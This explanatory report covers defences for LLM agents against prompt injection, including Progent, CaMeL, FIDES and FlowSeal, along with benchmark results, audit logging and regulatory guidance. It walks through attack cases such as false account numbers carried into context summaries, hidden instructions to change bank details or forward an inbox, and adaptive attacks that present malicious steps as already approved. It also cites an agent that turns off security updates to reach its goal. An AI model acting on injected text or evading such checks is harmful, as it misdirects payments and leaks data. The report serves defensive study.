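An agent's permissions are harder to restrict when nobody can predict what its task will require. One option is to fix them when the user makes the first request. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* using Progent, a research system that turns a user's request into a list of permitted actions. When users followed one task with another, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with the fixed list, and in 41 when Progent wrote a new list for each request.

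The Frontier Model Forum describes a more ambitious version, in which an agent gets each permission only when needed and loses it straight afterwards. The Forum lists this as an open research problem, partly because repeated approvals would be a nuisance in recurring tasks such as updating a calendar every day.

### When a summary replaces the user's words

Renewing permissions at each request creates a weakness in long sessions. When the context is nearly full, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. Claude Code and Codex insert this summary as a user message, as they did with all 1,108 automatic summaries that Fei and colleagues recorded. If the summary includes text from an attacker's document, a permission system that reads the latest user message may treat that text as the user's wishes.

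In one experiment, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After the software had summarised the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When one model wrote the permissions from the summary, they allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, compared with 59% for a stronger model. Permissions written from the user's own messages never allowed it. In another test, an agent working under the faulty permissions paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

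Better summaries would not fully solve this. The newest models flagged almost every injected instruction they kept in a summary, but they rarely flagged a false account number, because it looks like a real one.

The researchers' solution is to keep the user's messages word for word, with a code that shows if they have been changed, and to base the agent's permissions only on those messages. The agent can still read the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 attacked sessions. The researchers tested this method in replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a commercial agent. It doesn't help when the user tells the agent to take the account number from the document, as in "pay whatever the notice says". The invoice agent avoids this problem if the payment system takes account numbers only from the supplier records.

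The experiment used a modified Progent, because the original writes its permissions only once per session. But commercial products also judge actions against the user's messages, as Codex does with its automatic reviewer. Since 15 October 2026, OpenAI has labelled summaries as the assistant's words. When the researchers rewrote a saved summary to say that the user wanted to pay the attacker, the reviewer approved 5 of 33 payments before this change and none after it.

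The same confusion can arise when one agent delegates work to another. In Claude Code, the second agent receives its instructions as a user message, although the first agent's model wrote them. If the first agent has read a malicious email, the second may receive the attacker's request as an ordinary task. To prevent this, each agent would have to pass on the original user's identity and words, and the intersection rule would have to include the rights of every agent in the chain. The second agent could then never do more than the first, however the first had worded the request.

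## Designs that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

A permission check compares a request with a list of what is allowed. It usually can't tell whether the request came from the user's instructions or a stranger's email, so it approves a payment to a supplier on file even if an injected instruction caused it. Several research systems are designed to fix this, on the assumption that the model can be fooled. They use ordinary software around the model to limit what untrusted text can influence.

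Narisetty and colleagues trace these designs to security work from the 1970s. One ancestor is the reference monitor, a check outside the program that must run on every action, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Another is Biba's integrity model, under which a program that has read untrustworthy data may no longer change anything trustworthy. Applied strictly, Biba's rule would stop the invoice agent from paying any invoice it had read. The newer designs are therefore meant to let the agent use the contents of an email without showing them to the part that chooses actions.

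### Two models with separate jobs

Willison proposed the basic pattern in 2023. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return a value such as a date or an amount. The planner refers to these values by name, so it might call the payment tool with "the amount from invoice 1", and ordinary software fills in the number without showing it to the planner. An instruction hidden in an email reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools to carry it out.

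This works well when the planner can choose its steps without seeing the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls completes it, whatever the data contain. Forwarding the latest invoice to a colleague is an example. Carrying out everything on a to-do list is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. Paying invoices falls between the two, because the possible steps are known in advance but whether the agent should pay or query each invoice depends on the data.

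### The invoice agent under CaMeL

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), handles such choices by having the planner write its plan as a program. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes the program from the user's request alone, a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted data, and software checks every tool call against rules about where each argument came from.

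If a clerk asks the invoice agent to process the morning's invoices, the program might do the following for each one:

1. Fetch the email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the supplier number, the invoice number and the amount.
3. Look up that supplier's bank account and contract in the company's files.
4. If the amount is within the contract's limit, pay it to that account. Otherwise, send the supplier a standard query.

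An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line, records each value's source and permitted readers.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Email text | The supplier (untrusted) | Accounts staff, this supplier |
| Amount | The email, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | Accounts staff, this supplier |
| Bank account | Company records | Accounts staff, this supplier |
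| Contract limit | Company records | Accounts staff, this supplier |

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the company's rules. One rule might require the account for a payment to come from company records, and another might allow an email to go only to people who are permitted to read everything in it.

Suppose a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to change the bank details on file. The quarantined model may well follow it, but that model has no tools, and the program has no step that edits supplier records. Trying to make the model return a new account number would also fail, because the program takes the account from the company's records and a rule would block a payment to any other account.

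The *task* determines how much of this protection comes from the plan and how much from the rules. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use. In the other 47, the program already contained what the attacker needed, so only the rules could stop the attack. A plan can also leave the choice of action to untrusted text. When a user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. With the rules switched off, two attacks succeeded this way.

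A false invoice can still be paid. Suppose a supplier delivers goods worth €480 but bills for €4,800, and the contract allows orders of up to €5,000. The email contains no hidden instruction. The quarantined model correctly extracts €4,800, the account comes from the company's records, and the interpreter makes the payment. A rule against taking amounts from untrusted email would block this payment, but it would also block every honest one. Catching the false amount requires comparing the invoice with a purchase order, as described earlier.

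Garby and colleagues found the same problem in their own agent, which resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In the two successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's designers exclude this kind of attack from the threats they cover. Ma and colleagues forged a bill with a notice that the payee's account had changed. It got past a filter because no sentence in it read like an instruction to an AI.

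### Label arithmetic in FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time. It attaches an information-flow label to every piece of data, recording how far the source is trusted and who may read the contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual scheme, with two levels of trust and either two levels of secrecy or a list of readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, a and b, the result gets the worse label on both counts:

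trust(a + b) = trusted, only if a and b are both trusted

readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

The invoice agent's labels might combine like this:

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Email from supplier A | Untrusted | Accounts, supplier A |
| Contract with supplier A | Trusted | Accounts, legal, supplier A |
| Contract with supplier B | Trusted | Accounts, legal, supplier B |
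| A's email + A's contract | Untrusted | Accounts, supplier A |
| A's email + B's contract | Untrusted | Accounts |

An action runs only if the labels meet its requirements. If information may be emailed only to people permitted to read it, the agent can answer supplier A using A's own contract, but a reply that draws on supplier B's contract can't leave the accounts department. This prevents supplier A from using an injected instruction to learn B's prices. If payments require trusted data, nothing derived from supplier A's email can trigger one, however persuasive the text is.

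That second requirement would soon stop the agent from acting, because once the model reads an untrusted email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every action it then proposes. FIDES avoids this by storing the email outside the context and giving the planner only a name for it. It hides only data that would worsen the context's label, and the planner reads everything else normally.

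Sometimes the planner needs information from a hidden item. It can query a quarantined model, whose answer must fit a fixed form, such as a number or a yes or no. An attacker may be able to change the answer from no to yes but can't insert instructions, so a company might make an exception and trust such answers. This is safe only if a wrong answer does little harm. A false "yes" to whether an invoice has been approved could cost the company as much as any injection. Garby and colleagues report that Costa and colleagues left this exception switched off in their evaluation, and warn that an auditor looking at a single run could not tell a harmless exception from a leak.

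Secrecy labels also help against people who obtain information without injecting anything. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who shares a document with a blank section for the agent to complete. The agent fills in another person's health details because the request resembles ordinary teamwork. The paper's system, FlowSeal, checks every write and share from outside the model, and it cut the rate of such leaks from 52.2% to 0.5%. In a test with live Gmail and Notion services, the leak rate for a related trick was 34.7% under a defence that relied on the model's judgement and zero under FlowSeal. FlowSeal still uses a separate model to judge whether a proposed text reveals a protected record, and the study does not cover prompt injection.

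### Rules for each tool call in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the permission system in the summary experiment above, places a check between the agent and its tools rather than tracking where values came from. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the check blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule for the invoice agent could allow payments of up to €5,000 to accounts on a list.

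In Progent, a model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Injected text could influence those proposals, so Progent compares the old and new rules using a solver, a program that works out the consequences of logical conditions. If the new rules allow nothing the old ones prohibited, they take effect automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve them.

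In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email.

| What the agent reads | Proposed change to the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The email, which asks for a summary of recent mail in the workplace chat service Slack | Allow reading mail and posting to Slack | Wider, so it needs approval |
| The user's Slack name | Allow posts to that name only | Narrower, so it takes effect |
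| A recent email with an injected instruction to forward the inbox | Allow sending email | Wider, so it needs approval |

The solver can't distinguish the legitimate request for more access from the malicious one, since both widen the rules and both began with text in an email, so the approver has to. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of changes needed approval in their tests, so interruptions would be rare. But an approver who accepts from habit, as most of Anthropic's testers did, would approve the malicious request too. A company can also have Progent refuse every change that widens the rules, but then the agent could not complete this task.

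### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the published evidence comes from AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. The original *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attack text appears where outside text would naturally be, such as the body of an email. After each run, software checks the simulated accounts for changes such as a money transfer or a sent email.

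This produces two main figures, the share of user tasks completed and the share of attacks that succeeded. Neither means much alone, because a defence that blocked everything would stop every attack but complete no tasks. Completion rates without the defence are in brackets below.

| System | Tested by | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Its designers | None within the threats they cover | 77% (84%) |
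| CaMeL | Ma and colleagues, five models | 0–1.8% | 26–53% (63–90%) |
| CaMeL | Garby and colleagues, banking only | 0% | 38% (67–71% with the rules off) |
| Progent | Its designers | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About the same |
| Progent | Ma and colleagues, five models | 0.5–7.7% | 58–79% (63–90%) |
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues, one small model | 4.2%, down from 25.8% | 27% (45%) |

The rows use different models and tasks, and some of the completion rates come from runs under attack, so only figures within a row are comparable. Even so, outside testers found that CaMeL reduced task completion far more than its designers reported. The designers used o3, a strong OpenAI reasoning model, while Ma and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, which may write worse programs. Garby and colleagues blame strict rules, since completion nearly doubled when they switched the rules off, though a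 few attacks then got through. They tested only 16 tasks. CaMeL also costs more to run. Narisetty and colleagues report that it used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output, and model vendors charge for both.

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo once it had suitable rules. Without rules, practical attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so labelling data doesn't protect an agent unless the system also enforces rules based on the labels. Hiding data also lets an agent do more under the same rules. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent, and with OpenAI's o1 it completed 16% more.

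### Adaptive attacks on enforcement

Filters looked nearly perfect on fixed tests and then failed against adaptive attacks, so designs that enforce rules outside the model need to be tested against adaptive attacks too. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security on this kind of design, tried one on Progent. The attack text described the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already approved, to try to get the model that updates the rules to allow it. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack.

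This evidence is encouraging but weak. The researchers suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The tests used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one handwritten template. In the simulated workspace, no attack succeeded even without a defence, which lowers all the averages. On banking and Slack alone, attack success was about 39% without Progent, 6% with it and 4% under the adaptive attack. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The same small model wrote the rules, which may explain why task completion fell more here than in Ma and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4o wrote them.

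In AutoDojo, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues built on AgentDojo, a language model writes an injection, receives only its success rate, and revises it over six rounds. Against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate from zero to 28% for the filter PIGuard. The rate changed little for Progent, from 8.2% to 7.7%, and stayed at zero for CaMeL. Rewording an injection can get it past a filter, but it doesn't change where a bank account number came from. However, AutoDojo's attacker has a small budget and isn't told which defence is in place. Nasr and colleagues used stronger attacks to break twelve defences, but they didn't test Progent or CaMeL, and nobody has yet published a comparably strong attack on either.

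In the tests, the attack's success also depended heavily on how the user worded the request. With no defence, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 43% of the time when the user specified everything, 64% when some details came from outside text, and 88% when that text decided the action, though the last figure is based on only 24 cases. Paying a bill from a file is an example of the second case, because the file supplies the amount and the payee.

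On these averages, a company whose model already resists attacks may gain little from CaMeL. With no defence, 1.8% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. With CaMeL, 0.5% succeeded, but the share of tasks the model completed fell from 70% to 40%. A company would have a stronger reason to accept that loss if its agent could take an action so harmful that it needed a firm limit. If there are only one or two such actions, a narrow rule in the payment system may be cheaper.

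### Harder tasks

AgentDojo's tasks suit designs that plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. The benchmark's outside text also contains few helpful instructions, so a defence loses little by ignoring all of them. On a real checkout page, however, the agent should follow an instruction such as "Please log in first".

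The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily errands, combined with attacks to make 560 test cases. Every task requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve about three applications instead of one or two.

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Progent completed between 3% and 25%, while agents with no defence completed between 10% and 60%. The model writing Progent's rules made more mistakes when it had more tools to cover, and these accumulated until the rules blocked almost every useful tool call.

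These results probably understate what the systems could do in a business. The researchers told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, and some of the failed tasks might have succeeded if a person had been able to approve extra steps. CaMeL also needs rules written for each set of applications, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests.

Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to resist injections may be more practical. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, completed 55% of tasks in their tests, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded. But they tested it with a fixed attack, and Meta SecAlign was one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

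AgentPI, a benchmark from Wang and colleagues, covers five kinds of task in which the agent has to act on what it reads, such as following a configuration file. None of the eight defences tested combined strong protection, useful work and speed. Some defences that controlled the agent's actions tripled its running costs or refused tasks too early.

Newer systems leave the agent free to plan but check its tool calls just before they run. ROPE, from Ma and colleagues, blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as a payee, came from untrusted content. On the AgentDyn benchmark, GPT-4o-mini completed 43% of tasks with ROPE and 47% with no defence, and AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against ROPE 2.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell further, from 37% with no defence to 25% with ROPE.

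*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks both what a tool call would do and which untrusted material could have influenced it. On eight benchmarks, the system reduced the share of tasks completed by at most three percentage points, and none of 30 adaptive attacks got the agent to do something the user had not authorised. However, the paper's mathematical guarantee applies to a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can restore a call that one check has blocked, or alter a call and run it without checking it again.

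The designers of both systems ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest that the worst losses on open-ended tasks come from fixing the plan or the permitted tools too early, and that enforcement outside the model doesn't have to cause losses that large.

### Wrong labels and hidden leaks

Labels protect an agent only if they are assigned correctly. If a clerk pastes a supplier's text into a request, the software will treat it as the clerk's own words. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work. Labels must also be kept when data is stored, or an email summary saved in the supplier records will be treated as the company's own text.

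Software can also lose a label while handling the data. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer passage.

Other leaks can happen even when every input is labelled correctly. Suppose a program sets a note to "high", changes it to "low" if a secret bank balance is under €10,000, and then sends an email if the note is still "high". If the balance is €10,000 or more, the program skips the change. CaMeL marks the note as secret only if the change happens, so the email goes out and reveals that the balance is at least €10,000. This is called a side channel, because the program's behaviour reveals information without anyone copying the secret itself.

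CaMeL can leak more through repeated attempts. When a program fails, CaMeL reruns it from a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and enough attempts could reveal all of it. The CaMeL paper itself demonstrates two side channels and acknowledges that the system is vulnerable to them.

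In reply, Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label that every operation passes on. They gave a computer-checked proof that secret data cannot affect public results in this language, apart from declared exceptions and what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. To avoid the leak through retries, their agent develops its program on an artificial copy of the tools and runs it on real data only once it works. The proof covers the software that runs the agent, but it can't guarantee that a company labelled its supplier records correctly.

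Labelling errors are probably a greater danger to a business than side channels. An attacker can use a side channel only if the program has a suitable structure, and CaMeL's planner writes the program without seeing the attacker's text. A mislabelled database, by contrast, affects every task that reads it.

### Who writes the rules

People write CaMeL's rules and have to anticipate every tool and every legitimate use of it. Progent has a model write its rules, which saves work but brings back a component that can make mistakes or be misled. The solver prevents that model from widening the rules unnoticed later, but it can't check whether the first set was too permissive.

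Copty and colleagues derive their agent profiles from the company's policies, the agent's role and its configuration. If these conflict, company policy overrides the role, and the role overrides the configuration. A security team could use such a profile as a first draft of an agent's rules, though it is only as complete as the documents it is derived from.

Even correct rules can be too strict, because some tasks require untrusted text to trigger an important action. For example, a user may want the agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to a calendar. CaMeL asks the user to approve such actions, but users may do so without paying attention, as happens with other approval requests. Narisetty and colleagues consider handling such tasks the deepest open problem in the field.

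Garby and colleagues have the planner decide which untrusted values the program may rely on, before any outside text can influence the choice. In their banking tests, this raised the number of completed runs from 30 to 36 of 48 with one model and from 26 to 31 with another, but it also allowed the two successful attacks described earlier.

None of these designs can prevent a dishonest document from producing a misleading summary. If an attacker's text only misleads the person who reads the agent's answer, there is no tool call to block, and the CaMeL paper explicitly leaves such harm out of scope.

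### From prototypes to products

The systems tested above are research prototypes, and some would be much easier to adopt than others. Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools, and Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents. CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter, and FIDES requires them to adopt its planner. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES.

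Commercial products already contain narrower checks of the same kind. The policy feature on Amazon's agent platform resembles Progent, and Claude's web tool may visit an address only if it came from an allowed source. When Anthropic blocked links from fetched pages, it in effect stopped treating those pages as a trusted source.

A company whose task has fixed steps can build a simple version without waiting for a vendor. In the two-session design described earlier, its developers can replace the session that makes payments with a program they write. No model then chooses the tool calls, so the result is closer to conventional automation than to an agent. The program can't handle requests its developers didn't foresee, but paying invoices may not need that flexibility.

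## Audit records, official guidance and legal duties

Permission checks and labels can block a bad payment, but a firm may still have to explain one that went through. A bank, insurer or hospital that lets an agent handle customers' money or data should be able to say who authorised each action, what the agent had read beforehand, which versions of the software and plugins were running, and how the firm can reverse the action. No single law lists all four, but a firm that can't provide this information will struggle to explain a disputed action to a customer or regulator. It should check that it can do so before the agent goes live.

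### One log entry for one payment

An investigator can usually rerun an ordinary program on the same input and get the same result. An agent may act differently even when the prompt is identical, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out. The log therefore has to preserve what the agent received as well as what it did. An adequate entry for one payment by the invoice agent might look like this:

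| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and result | 4 December 2026, 09:14:07; payment accepted |
| Action | Pay €480 to supplier 2217, account on file, for invoice 5530 and purchase order 7719 |
| Agent | Invoice agent 3, using its own credential |
| Requested by | Clerk 118, with the request in the clerk's own words |
| Authority | Task token 6402; payment rules, version 12; all checks passed |
| Human approval | Not needed, because the invoice matches the order and is under €500 |
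| What the agent had read | The supplier's email and attachment (untrusted), the contract and the supplier record, with a saved copy and hash of each |
| Software | Versions of the model, agent program and system prompt; a hash of each skill and plugin; the tool descriptions received |
| How to reverse it | Cancel before 16:00; after that, ask the bank to recall the payment |
| Seal | A hash of this entry combined with the previous entry's seal |

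A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. If an email turns out to contain an injected instruction, the security team can search the log for the email's hash and find every other session that read it. The team can also find every payment made while a malicious version of a skill was installed.

The log needs to include the text the agent received, not just its web address, because the page can change. In AIR's test of a skill that relied on an online guide, the guide's page changed after people had installed the skill. The log also needs the clerk's exact words, because a model's summary may have replaced them by the time the agent pays.

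The payment system and the software around the model should write the audit entry, because the model's own account of its actions may be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log before it goes ahead. Its guidance describes a patching scenario in which the agent could delete firewall logs because nobody had set such a limit.

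The seal makes later changes detectable:

seal of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, seal of entry *n* − 1)

If someone alters entry 500, its seal no longer matches, and neither does any seal after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest seal to a separate system.

If an agent reads 100 kilobytes of text per task and handles 5,000 tasks a day, logging each item once would take about 500 megabytes a day, or roughly 180 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. But the software sends the whole context to the model at every step, so a log that copies every call in full could be several times larger and mostly repetition. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that such repetition makes it harder to find useful information.

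The log also holds copies of the contracts and customer details the agent has read, so it needs its own access limits and a deletion date. A complete log can show that a malicious email was in the agent's context when it made a payment, but not that the email caused the payment.

### Why a shared account fails

Suppose the agent pays a false invoice for €4,800. What the payment system records depends on how the agent signed in.

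| How the agent signs in | What the log records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| As the clerk | Clerk 118 paid €4,800 | Whether the clerk or the agent did it |
| Through an account shared by several agents | The finance automation account paid €4,800 | Which agent did it, and for whom |
| With its own identity, on the clerk's behalf | Invoice agent 3 paid €4,800 for clerk 118 | Why the agent did it |

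The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) reports that the first arrangement is already in use in sensitive work. It says private equity firms have let AI assistants use partners' credentials to search email and document stores when examining possible acquisitions, and AI agents at insurers have made claim decisions while signed in as human adjusters. The foundation, a non-profit that maintains identity standards, names none of these firms, and its standards would benefit from the changes it recommends, but the gap in the record follows directly from the shared login.

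Shared logins also interfere with other controls. Software that looks for unusual behaviour relies on each account belonging to one person with fairly regular habits. If an agent makes thousands of requests an hour under a clerk's name, it is harder to notice when a criminal has stolen the clerk's password. Suspending the account to stop the agent also locks out the clerk.

On the legal side, *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that payments and exchanges of health information often need non-repudiation, meaning that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it later. If a clerk and an agent share a login, the clerk can always blame the agent. Approving payments out of habit also weakens non-repudiation, so a log that records only "approved by clerk 118" is weak evidence that the clerk knew what the payment was. Recording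 what the approval box displayed and how long it was open would strengthen the evidence.

Giving each agent an identity is not enough when agents delegate to one another. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent, then to an outside company's agent. The last agent may receive only the identity of the agent that contacted it. Unless each agent passes on the earlier identities, the final log will be no more useful than one for a shared account.

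### The Five Eyes guidance

Six security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the source of the patching scenario. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has since issued a Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance sorts the risks into five categories.

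| Category | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or an attacker steals its identity |
| Design and configuration | The software relies on an old permission check, or fails to separate agents |
| Behaviour | An agent reaches its goal in a harmful way, such as turning off security updates to avoid restarting a server |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools |
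| Accountability | Nobody can trace which agent or decision caused an error |

The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models and as one way to cause harmful behaviour. They do not give it a category of its own.

The structural category covers failures that can occur without any single serious bug. In the guidance's example, a small fault makes agents keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, which others accept. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread because the agents trust each other's messages. In the accountability example, agents approve payments together. Each makes part of the decision and keeps its own log, so the company can't determine which agent made a mistake or show that it followed the rules.

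The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A company should first consider whether it could simplify or drop the task instead. If it does use an agent, it should give the agent little access at first and add more as the agent proves reliable. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The company should be able to restore an earlier version of the agent if it behaves unpredictably. Until standards and tests mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

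The guidance is not binding. The agencies describe it as general material, not legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

There is a good case that the advice is too restrictive. Taken literally, it rules out most of what businesses want from agents, including reading customers' mail and paying suppliers. It also makes no allowance for controls that reduce the risk. An agent that can pay only matched orders, to accounts on file, is much safer than one with a finance manager's login, though both handle money and confidential contracts. Leaving this work to people also carries risk, since clerks pay false invoices too. A blanket ban may also lead employees to use agents without telling the security team, which would leave no log.

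The guidance is inconsistent about the restriction. It recommends fresh credentials for high-impact actions and human approval for high-stakes ones, neither of which would be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. It also recommends expanding an agent's access gradually. The restriction makes more sense as a starting point, where "low-risk" describes the task after controls are in place. On that reading, the invoice agent could begin by drafting payments for a clerk, then make small matched payments itself. The agencies' caution is easier to defend for actions that nobody can undo, such as disclosing medical records.

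### Standards for agents

NIST is working on more detailed rules, but those for agents are at an early stage. In early 2026 it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote international standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. In February its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper includes basic questions, such as how a company might identify its agents. It also proposes work on logs that trace each action to an agent and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

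The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The listing describes a demonstration project as still planned. The centre has published a summary of the comments and still invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US federal agencies have had to use in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026. In October, NIST staff published a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

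Another NIST project could eventually create obligations. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply to their information systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes plans to adapt the catalogue to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. So far the page offers a draft outline only for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). Private companies must follow SP 800-53 only if a contract or another rule requires it.

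Guidance on incidents is more developed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, checking containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that use them. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The PocketOS deletion might qualify, but a payment caused by prompt injection would not. A company that copied this definition into its own response plan would therefore leave out prompt injection, one of its main risks.

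Two documents on the Five Eyes reading list are also voluntary. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. It starts with attacks that hijack an agent's goals, and also covers misuse of tools, abuse of privileges and compromised components. A company can use the list to check whether it has overlooked a type of attack, but the list does not set a minimum standard to meet. EN 304 223, from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to retirement. A customer can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

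### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and pricing life or health insurance. Paying a manufacturer's suppliers is not classed as high-risk. A company that adapts a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants could also take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or sells it under their own name.

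| Duty | What the Act asks | What it could mean for an agent that assesses loans |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system automatically records events, and the company using it keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | A record of each assessment and the documents behind it |
| Human oversight | Trained people can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | A loan officer who can reject the agent's assessment |
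| Security | The system resists outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour | Tests with instructions hidden in applicants' documents |

For most high-risk uses, the Act requires logs to contain enough information to identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not list specific fields. A company could therefore comply with a record less detailed than the invoice entry above. The Act's oversight rules address people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Its security rules mention inputs designed to make a model err, which probably include prompt injection, though the Act does not use that term. It requires an "appropriate" level of protection but does not set a maximum attack success rate.

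These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A bank that deploys a loan agent now must still comply with existing financial and data protection law.

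### Duties already in force in US health care

Older laws can apply to AI agents without mentioning them. One example is the Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which binds health insurers, most health care providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. These organizations must give each user a unique identifier, verify the identity of anyone seeking access to electronic patient data, record activity in systems that hold such data, and regularly review those records.

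If a hospital lets an agent summarise patient records under a nurse's login, the hospital's log will attribute every record the agent opens to the nurse, which defeats the purpose of a unique identifier. The rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access. It does not say whether an agent counts as an entity, but giving the agent its own identity is the safer choice.

The agent platform is also likely to need its own activity records, because patient data enters the agent's context. If an outside vendor runs the platform and handles this data for the hospital, HIPAA requires a contract that commits the vendor to protecting it. For many purposes, HIPAA's Privacy Rule also limits an organisation to using the minimum patient information necessary, much as least privilege would, although disclosures to a provider for treatment are exempt. An agent that checks insurance claims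 should therefore not have access to every patient's full history.

None of this requires the hospital to record which text led the agent to open a file. If an injected instruction made the agent read a record it was allowed to read, the log could satisfy the rule and still look normal.

### What a security certificate shows

Companies often ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. These are useful evidence of how a vendor runs its business, but they don't measure how well an agent resists prompt injection.

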